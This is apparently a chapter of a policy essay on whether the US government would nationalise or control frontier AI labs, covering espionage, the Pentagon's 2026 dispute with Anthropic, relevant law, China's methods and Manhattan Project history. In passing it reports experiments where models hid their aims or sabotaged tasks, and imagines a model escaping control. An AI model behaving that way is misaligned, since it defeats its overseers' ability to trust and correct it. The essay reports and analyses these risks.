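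Two public cases show that insiders are a danger. In March 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. A jury convicted him in January 2026. On 30 September 2026 a team sweeping OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a hidden recorder plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national who had joined in July 2025. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that he planned to plant more devices in sensitive areas.

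OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data, and early reports named no foreign government as his sponsor. If the charge against him is true, it supports Aschenbrenner's view that labs hire people without enough vetting. But OpenAI itself found the device and worked with the FBI to investigate, which private companies can do without giving up control.

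Secure buildings also wouldn't stop distillation, because a company can train its model on Claude's answers without entering Anthropic's offices. In November 2026, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. Some Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks that hid where requests came from, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Project could prevent distillation by withholding its best model from customers, but honest foreign customers would then lose access too.

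Government ownership doesn't guarantee secrecy either, since Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Harris and Harris recommend that the National Security Agency help the labs with security even if no national project goes ahead. They also warn that strict vetting would be damaging because a large share of frontier researchers are foreign, many of them Chinese. The risk of espionage is a good reason for labs and governments to cooperate, but it justifies government command only if the labs won't or can't take the necessary precautions.

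### Would a government handle it better?

Aschenbrenner imagines researchers noticing that their latest model may be escaping their control, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions, and that competition would push companies to carry on.

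Merging the labs could make it easier to pause when a warning sign appears. Suppose that American labs are six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of each other. If the leading lab stops for three months to investigate, its American rivals overtake it. A merged project could stop for the same three months and still be three months ahead of China, provided that China hadn't stolen the weights.

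But a government that fears losing to China might refuse to stop too. Aschenbrenner assumes researchers will probably learn to control superintelligence. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that later experiments have weakened this assumption, because models in them hid their aims or sabotaged their tasks. If the assumption is wrong, a government racing to build a weapon could end up with a system that nobody controls.

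Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with continued private development under light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases. In their view, a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would have the most dangerous models, but would raise the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. These ratings are their own judgements, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

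Aschenbrenner isn't confident that the government would be competent. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists who spoke to Harris and Harris, including some inside government, thought it would run such a project poorly from day to day, because fast-moving AI research needs quick decisions about people and money. Harris and Harris therefore suggest that the labs do the research while officials supervise the project and closely monitor its security, safety and chain of command. The hurried order of June 2026, whose technical basis Anthropic disputed, gives some support to these doubts.

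The government would also struggle to pay for the whole project. Harris and Harris note that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. They suggest keeping private investors and letting them earn a return from any model the project considers safe to sell. Those investors would want customers in Germany and Brazil for the same reasons as today's investors, although officials would decide which models they could sell.

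#### Would checks on power survive?

Aschenbrenner's case for a lawful chain of command is easier to accept than his confidence about dates. If superintelligence were the most powerful weapon, a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to restrain the company, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days, after about 700 employees threatened to resign. Constitutions, courts and civilian control of the armed forces have lasted much longer. Aschenbrenner adds that democracies don't restrain their governments' nuclear weapons by letting private companies have their own.

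However, those older safeguards depend partly on people who can refuse, such as the generals Aschenbrenner mentions who would disobey illegal orders. In a footnote about private labs, he says that a chief executive wouldn't need the staff's cooperation to seize power, because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president whose AI systems had replaced soldiers and officials wouldn't need their cooperation either. Merging the labs would also remove rival companies that might expose or resist an abuse of power.

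To address this problem, Harris and Harris want several people to approve major decisions, researchers to have a direct line to the project's overseers, and whistleblowers to have legal protection, all before the project builds anything dangerous. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, and he wants Congress to know about The Project, unlike the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president didn't know about. These safeguards would be better than trusting one chief executive, but nobody has tested them on a system that could outthink its overseers. They would also make the project accountable to Americans, and a president could follow them all and still deny the technology to everyone abroad.

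### Would a national project provoke rivals?

Aschenbrenner wants the government to win the race and then use its lead to stop dangerous countries and terrorists from building superintelligence. But rivals may act before it wins. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would sabotage an American project rather than accept permanent inferiority. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. The United States could threaten Chinese projects in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The paper warns against a Manhattan Project for AI, although Schmidt's own think tank had recommended programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project only months earlier.

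Such a standoff would work only if each side could see the other's projects and damage them. Barnett and Scher doubt that these conditions would last. Today's training runs need many thousands of chips in large buildings, but better methods might make the runs smaller and easier to hide.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that if superintelligence would be decisive in war, racing for it is extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose everything has a motive to attack first, and haste makes it more likely that the winner loses control of its system or uses it to end democracy at home. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

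The following numbers, which are invented, show how this works. Each one is the value of an outcome to the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The United States races | 6 | 2 |

The United States does best by doing whatever China does. If p is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one third. But if winning while China held back were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be better whatever China did. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the winner of a race would be safe. Aschenbrenner thinks a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe, while Katzke and Futerman think that trying to gain one would cause the dangers it was meant to avoid.

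Harris and Harris reply that an American company close to superintelligence would provoke China as well. Some of the security specialists they interviewed thought that China would probably steal the model and sabotage the company at the last minute. That is plausible, but a declared national project would start the confrontation sooner. Everyone they asked agreed that the project's electricity use would make it impossible to hide. China would also have much less doubt about the purpose of a government programme to build a decisive weapon than about that of a company that sells chatbots around the world. Harris and Harris also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI development from the first day, which would itself be a provocation.

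Aschenbrenner proposes offering other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they agree not to build superintelligence themselves. To accept, China would have to trust the United States to keep its word after winning the race.

### His predictions so far

The table compares the chapter's main dated predictions with events up to December 2026.

| Prediction | His date | What has happened | Result |
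|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings in more than $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $135 billion a year by September 2026 | Fulfilled for the industry as a whole |
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test on which experts with PhDs scored about 70% | Fulfilled on tests |
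| Some companies are worth $10 trillion | 2025–26 | Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion in May 2026 | Not yet |
| Washington becomes alarmed and considers an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | The commission had recommended one in 2024; the government blocked two models in June 2026, and in October Trump named the head of a "Super Intelligence Force" | Partly |
| AI agents widely automate software engineering and other office jobs | 2027–28 | Models complete long programming projects but still fail often at ordinary office work | Partly |
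| The leading labs merge into a national effort | By 2027–28 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete | Not yet |
| Congress spends trillions on chips and power | By 2027–28 | No known appropriation comes close | Not yet |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | By 2027–28 | Some allies can use American models, but they have no joint project | Not yet |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026–2028 | No known move | Not yet |

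*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which covers events up to May 2026, also found that Aschenbrenner forecast technology well and politics poorly. It suggests that computing power and electricity use follow steady trends, while political coalitions depend on elections and personalities. It also notes that he runs an investment fund that could profit from many of the policies he recommends. That's a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't affect which of his predictions came true.

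Until the spring of 2026, American policy was moving away from The Project in some respects. The government allowed Nvidia to sell more advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and approved the sale of 70,000 leading chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A government that saw AI as the next atomic bomb would have been unlikely to allow these sales. The June order and the chip rule of November 2026 moved policy back towards stricter control.

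The June order is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner so far, because officials overruled a private company within days of seeing a model's alarming ability to hack. But they settled for early access to future models and promises about safeguards, and let the company decide what to train next. Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2028. If the labs are still deciding for themselves what to train then, his central prediction will have failed, even if they have signed many defence contracts.

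## How governments can control a lab without owning it

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects Washington to merge the labs into a single project. In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers argued that it would more likely leave them separate and tighten its control over each, which they called soft nationalisation. They thought a merger would be hard because frontier AI, unlike nuclear research in the 1940s, already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers, and because Google's and Meta's labs were part of companies worth over $1 trillion each. Officials would also fear that a merger would end the competition that had put America ahead, and they could probably get the security they wanted more easily without one.

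The researchers listed thirteen groups of policies that a government could use instead of owning a lab. The mildest include asking to see test results and stationing an official permanently in each lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. Stricter policies would require labs to get permission for large training runs or for particular customers. The strictest include choosing a lab's directors, as the US government did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and becoming the only distributor of the strongest models. The researchers expected officials to move towards the stricter policies as threats grew, and to consider full ownership only as a last resort.

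Events in 2026 fit this prediction well. The government blocked two Anthropic models for 18 days and approved the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and both companies stayed private and independent. But almost any government action short of ownership would fit it, including much of what Aschenbrenner expects. The two predictions differ most clearly on whether the labs will merge, and so far none have.

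### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, is the broadest existing tool. It lets the president make a company accept national defence orders and fill them before its other orders, and direct scarce materials and services to where the president thinks the country needs them. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. In 2020 President Trump used the act to make General Motors build ventilators. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make labs report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025.

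Suppose the Pentagon ordered three months of a lab's computing capacity under the act. A hospital in Nairobi that relied on the lab's model would have to wait behind the Pentagon, and the act would protect the lab from a lawsuit over the delay. The government would have to pay for the capacity, but it wouldn't need to buy shares in the lab.

It is less clear that the act could force a lab to change its product. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. A lab could argue that its limits on use are among those terms, and that a model retrained without safeguards is an item it has never sold. The government could answer that it can rewrite these rules. No court has settled this. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

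Security clearances give officials influence over any lab that wants classified work. Officials can examine its managers, ask it to limit the influence of foreign owners, and refuse access to staff they don't trust. Courts rarely overrule them, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But a lab that loses its clearance can still sell to customers who don't require one. Robert Oppenheimer lost his role in nuclear policy when the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance in 1954, but he kept his job running a research institute in Princeton.

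The government can also order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and forbid the applicant to disclose the invention if an agency thinks publication would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. More than 6,000 orders are in force, many of them on military technology. The inventor can claim compensation but risks up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. A lab can largely avoid such orders by not applying for patents, and most labs already protect their training methods as trade secrets. Nuclear weapons designs are secret by law from the moment someone thinks of them, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI.

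Data centres need land and electricity, and the federal government can offer a good deal of both. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. As the landlord, the department can write security requirements into a lease. In an emergency it can also order power plants to run and direct where their electricity goes, and in 2025 it used this authority to keep old coal plants open. However, these orders are temporary, and a lab that dislikes a federal lease can build on private land. The government would have more control if private sites ran short of electricity.

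A government can influence a lab most easily through its own spending. When an agency buys a model, it can set conditions on security, testing and use, and a lab that refuses them normally loses only the sale. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to impose a heavier penalty for refusal by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

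American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had special versions for national security work. Their terms of use were already looser than the public's and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without a person making the decision.

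Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that surveillance law was too weak. For example, agencies can lawfully buy some data about Americans' movements, and an AI could combine it with millions of other records far faster than any team of analysts. Some surveillance could therefore be lawful only because legislators had not foreseen it.

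The Pentagon thought that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Nobody would want to wait for a supplier to answer the phone during a missile attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He says a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of something the armed forces depend on.

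On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential to national security.

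Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which sells computing services to the military, from supplying the chips that Anthropic runs on. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

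On 2 March, Michael signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March but never used the Defense Production Act. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

#### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

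| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | A supplier may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
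| Next step | The government planned to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the California designation and Trump's order within weeks. The government appealed on 2 April, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). In August Lin made the block permanent. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company. The government plans to appeal this ruling too, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

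The evidence before Lin undercut the Pentagon's main technical claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Once the military has installed a model on its own systems, Anthropic can't see the questions, change the answers or turn the model off. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect.

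The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in April they refused to suspend the designation during the war with Iran, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing. In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld it. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse a task the Pentagon needed done.

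Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but they conflict over why the Pentagon acted. The Washington majority thought it acted because the negotiation failed, not because of Anthropic's speech. Lin's explanation seems to fit the evidence better, since Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons that the risk had grown, and Hegseth publicly accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". The Pentagon's worry about future versions is understandable, but it could have addressed this by buying from another company.

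The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the Washington ruling could apply well beyond AI. The firm asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection would now be a supply chain risk.

#### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a new hearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018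 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

Until then the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude, but it can affect companies abroad. A German firm that makes parts for an American weapons manufacturer may have to report where it uses Claude on that contract, and stop if the Pentagon tells it to.

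On 20 November, the day after Anthropic listed on the stock market, Michael told CNBC that the company's products were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those exclusions are broader than the two restrictions that the California court said Anthropic had insisted on. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

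The Pentagon didn't get Anthropic to drop its two restrictions. The company could refuse because nearly all its customers were outside the Pentagon, and in November it raised $81.3 billion from investors. But it says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, and a smaller lab might have given in. If defence contracts became a large part of every lab's revenue, the same threat would be much more effective.

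### Would officials want full nationalisation?

The dispute made technology executives talk openly about nationalisation. In March 2026 Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the military, told his peers that taking away white-collar jobs and refusing to help the armed forces would obviously lead to "the nationalization of our technology", Futurism reported. Elon Musk replied, "Good point." Karp's company benefits when other technology firms cooperate with the Pentagon, but he may be right about the politics, since a lab that had angered both workers and generals would have few allies in Congress.

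Sam Altman was more ambivalent. He said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this didn't look very likely on the current trajectory. An executive who expects regulation has some reason to sound relaxed about it, but it is striking that the head of a leading lab doesn't regard private control of AGI as obviously better.

Governments often end up owning companies because they rescue them, as the United States did with General Motors in 2009. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. He argued that America had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would replace any that failed. His argument would be weaker if one lab had pulled far ahead, or if a single failure threatened the banks that had lent to all of them.

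In an R Street Institute essay, Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership ("hard" nationalisation) and equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships ("soft" nationalisation). His main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work. Competing firms find out by trying different ones, whereas officials in a partly state-owned industry would have to choose which firms deserve support and which uses are desirable. He also fears for free speech, because the government would have influence over systems that people use to find and express ideas. To deal with AI's risks and profits, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every company.

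The Pentagon dispute gives Thierer's argument some support, because officials singled out one company and a judge found that they had done so to punish its speech. But competition does little to stop a spy from copying a lab's weights, and it can discourage a lab from pausing over a safety problem. If one company had the only superintelligence, Thierer's case for a market of many experiments would no longer apply, and the choice would be between control by that company and control by officials.

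### Could a president simply seize a lab?

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman faced a strike that would have shut down the steel industry. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The owners kept their shares, and the mills were usually still run by the same managers, who then had to follow the government's instructions. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

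Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman's seizure. Being commander-in-chief did not let him take over private property at home to keep production going. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

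A president who sent officials to take over OpenAI on his own authority would therefore probably lose in court, though perhaps only after they had copied the weights. *Youngstown* would not protect the company if Congress had approved the seizure, which it might do within days of a serious AI attack. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 law that is still in force lets the president order certain military supplies from a company and take over its plant if it refuses. It is unclear whether a trained model would count as one of those supplies.

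The case also gives less protection against milder measures. Anthropic relied on it to challenge Trump's order that federal agencies stop using its products. This was the only claim Lin rejected entirely, because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the power to give the order.

#### What the leading labs would cost

Even with Congress's approval, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means the market price. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the government might have to pay even if it seized only the weights.

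Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The share price had risen to $97.17 by the end of the first day, but the newspaper puts the company's value at that point at about $1.27 trillion. The two valuations are presumably based on different share counts. With the larger count, the closing price would value the company at about $1.76 trillion.

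OpenAI has no public share price, but if the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth nearly $200 billion in September, the whole company was worth about $770 billion. Investors might now value it as highly as Anthropic. Buying both companies would cost about $2 trillion at the lower valuation for each, and about $3.5 trillion at the higher. That is 29% to 50% of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in the 2025 fiscal year, or two to four years of the defence budget.

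Google DeepMind has no separate price because it belongs to Alphabet, which was worth more than $4 trillion in early 2026. Buying all of Alphabet as well would raise the total to between $6 trillion and $7.5 trillion, about a year of federal spending. The government would presumably try to buy only DeepMind, but would then have to separate it from the chips, data centres and products it shares with Google.

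The government could borrow these enormous sums, and it would receive the labs' future profits. Interest on $3 trillion at 4.5% would be $135 billion a year. But the purchase would not include the researchers, who could resign, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

Controlling a lab costs a government much less than buying it. Courts don't usually treat a regulation as a taking unless it destroys most of a property's value, so the government owed Anthropic no compensation for blocking its models in June. An official who only wants to decide who can use a model has little reason to spend $1.5 trillion on the company that made it. This difference in cost is probably the best argument for the soft nationalisation thesis.

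### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the promises "morally binding", according to MeriTalk, but they are voluntary, so no court could enforce them.

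Five days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he has told federal agencies to use it, so neither the accord nor the Force is specifically about AI that is smarter than people. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and it had 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027.

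The Force will consider whether labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards, Hindustan Times reported. Clayton has said people want the government to be "the cop on the beat". He cited Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, even if the AI acted autonomously.

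A duty to report would be a light form of control, similar to what Biden required in 2023, but it would help officials decide when to intervene more forcefully. The Force will also consider the harm that excessive regulation could do. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo used to justify the company's exclusion. He will help write the advice on how the government should treat AI companies.

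Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by legislation. Without legislation, a later president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it. None of its reported members represents another country, and Trump says its aims are to keep America in the lead and improve Americans' lives.

### How China steers its AI companies

The Chinese state has ways to influence a private company that an American president lacks. One is the "golden share", a stake of about 1% that carries special rights. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Reports in 2023 described a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary. ByteDance and Alibaba both build leading AI models. ByteDance has said its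 arrangement concerns Chinese licences and doesn't affect its business abroad.

A 1% stake would give an ordinary investor almost no power, but the state's stake matters because its director can watch decisions from inside and object early, and because managers know that the same state controls their licences. The best-documented golden shares are in companies that publish news and videos, where the obvious purpose is censorship. There is less evidence that the state uses them to direct AI research.

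The Communist Party also has members inside companies. Under its constitution, any workplace with at least three party members should have a branch, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions a branch needs for its activities. In state-owned companies, party committees have a formal role in major decisions. In private ones their influence varies, and many branches may do little more than hold meetings. Still, a branch gives officials another way to learn what a company is doing and to tell it what they want.

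The evidence about travel comes from journalists' sources, not from published orders. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel abroad freely and that its owner, the investment firm High-Flyer, was holding their passports. The American government can prosecute a researcher who steals secrets or exports controlled technology, but it can't normally stop researchers from travelling abroad.

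These methods cost little and rarely end up in court. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, sue it in two cities, win one of the cases and then sell shares to the public, all within a year. A Chinese company that openly defied the armed forces could not expect to do the same. Chinese authorities halted Ant Group's record stock market flotation in 2020, days after Jack Ma, co-founder of its affiliate Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech.

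China has so far let its labs share their models with the rest of the world, despite its tighter control over them. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both published the weights of strong models, which a hospital in Nairobi can download and keep. The state evidently sees some advantage in this, perhaps because free models win users for Chinese technology abroad. It could stop future releases without first winning a lawsuit.

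## What happened when states took over earlier technologies

Governments have taken control of important technologies with very different results. After the Second World War, the United States kept nearly all of atomic energy in government hands until 1954 and stopped sharing it with Britain, which had helped to develop it. But it returned the radio stations, railways and telephones it took over in the First World War, each within three years. Britain bought most of an oil company in 1914 and left its managers in charge, and the US armed forces opened GPS to anyone with a receiver. Anyone who expects governments to treat superintelligence like the atomic bomb, as Leopold Aschenbrenner does, needs to explain why they wouldn't treat it like radio or GPS.

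### Atomic energy

#### Companies built the bomb for the government

President Roosevelt approved full-scale work on atomic bombs in December 1942, when the United States was at war and feared that Germany would get them first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, says that officials had committed themselves to the project step by step since 1939, and that no single decision created it. By the end of the war, the government had spent about $2.2 billion on the project, roughly 1% of what the American economy produced in 1944.

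The Army directed the Manhattan Project and the government owned the plants, but private companies did most of the building and running. The engineering firm Stone & Webster designed and built a plant that separated uranium with giant magnets, and Tennessee Eastman, part of Kodak, operated it. Union Carbide operated another uranium plant, K-25, which cost $512 million and was the largest factory under one roof in the world.

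The chemical company DuPont was reluctant to produce the Manhattan Project's plutonium. It thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely, and it didn't want critics to call it a war profiteer, as they had after the First World War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), Roosevelt had to telephone the company's president to persuade him. DuPont then insisted on a fee of one dollar and gave the government all the patents. It could afford these terms because it made its money from nylon and other chemicals. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business, so a one-dollar contract for their models would cost their investors almost everything.

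Much of the uranium came from the Belgian Congo. The Army paid $1.60 a pound for 1,250 tonnes of ore that a Belgian mining company had already shipped to New York, then ordered another 3,000 tons from the mine. The Congolese miners who dug the ore had no say in its sale or use.

#### How Britain lost its share

British scientists had worked out that an atomic bomb was possible before the American project began, and many of them later joined it. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms of cooperation at Quebec in August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* shows that they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, and in July 1945 it formally consented to the bombing of Japan.

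Britain did much worse on money. Because the United States was paying most of the cost, Churchill gave up any claim to benefits from commercial use after the war beyond what the US president considered "fair and just". In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt promised full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat, unless both countries agreed to end it. Both agreements were secret. When Roosevelt died the following April, American officials couldn't at first find their copy of the second one, because someone had filed it with papers about the navy.

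President Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed another promise in November 1945, of "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this entitled Britain to help with building plutonium reactors. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department adviser, recorded in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that Truman said nobody had told him the phrase meant that. Truman said it covered only basic science. American officials also worried that reactors in Britain would be exposed to attack in a future war.

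Congress then made the argument largely irrelevant by passing the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which banned any exchange of information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards were in place. Anyone who passed on secret data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement. Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored the act, told Churchill in 1952 that Congress wouldn't have passed it in that form if he had seen the agreement.

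Britain still had some leverage because it bought uranium jointly with the United States. From July 1946 they split new ore equally, but Britain's reactors weren't ready, so its share piled up while the American weapons programme ran short. In January 1948 a new bargain gave the United States most of the ore and Britain information on nine agreed topics. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over using the bomb. Arneson acknowledged that even on the nine topics the United States shared less than Britain wanted. Countries that supply today's chip industry could try for a similar trade, though Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, much as Britain then relied on it for economic aid.

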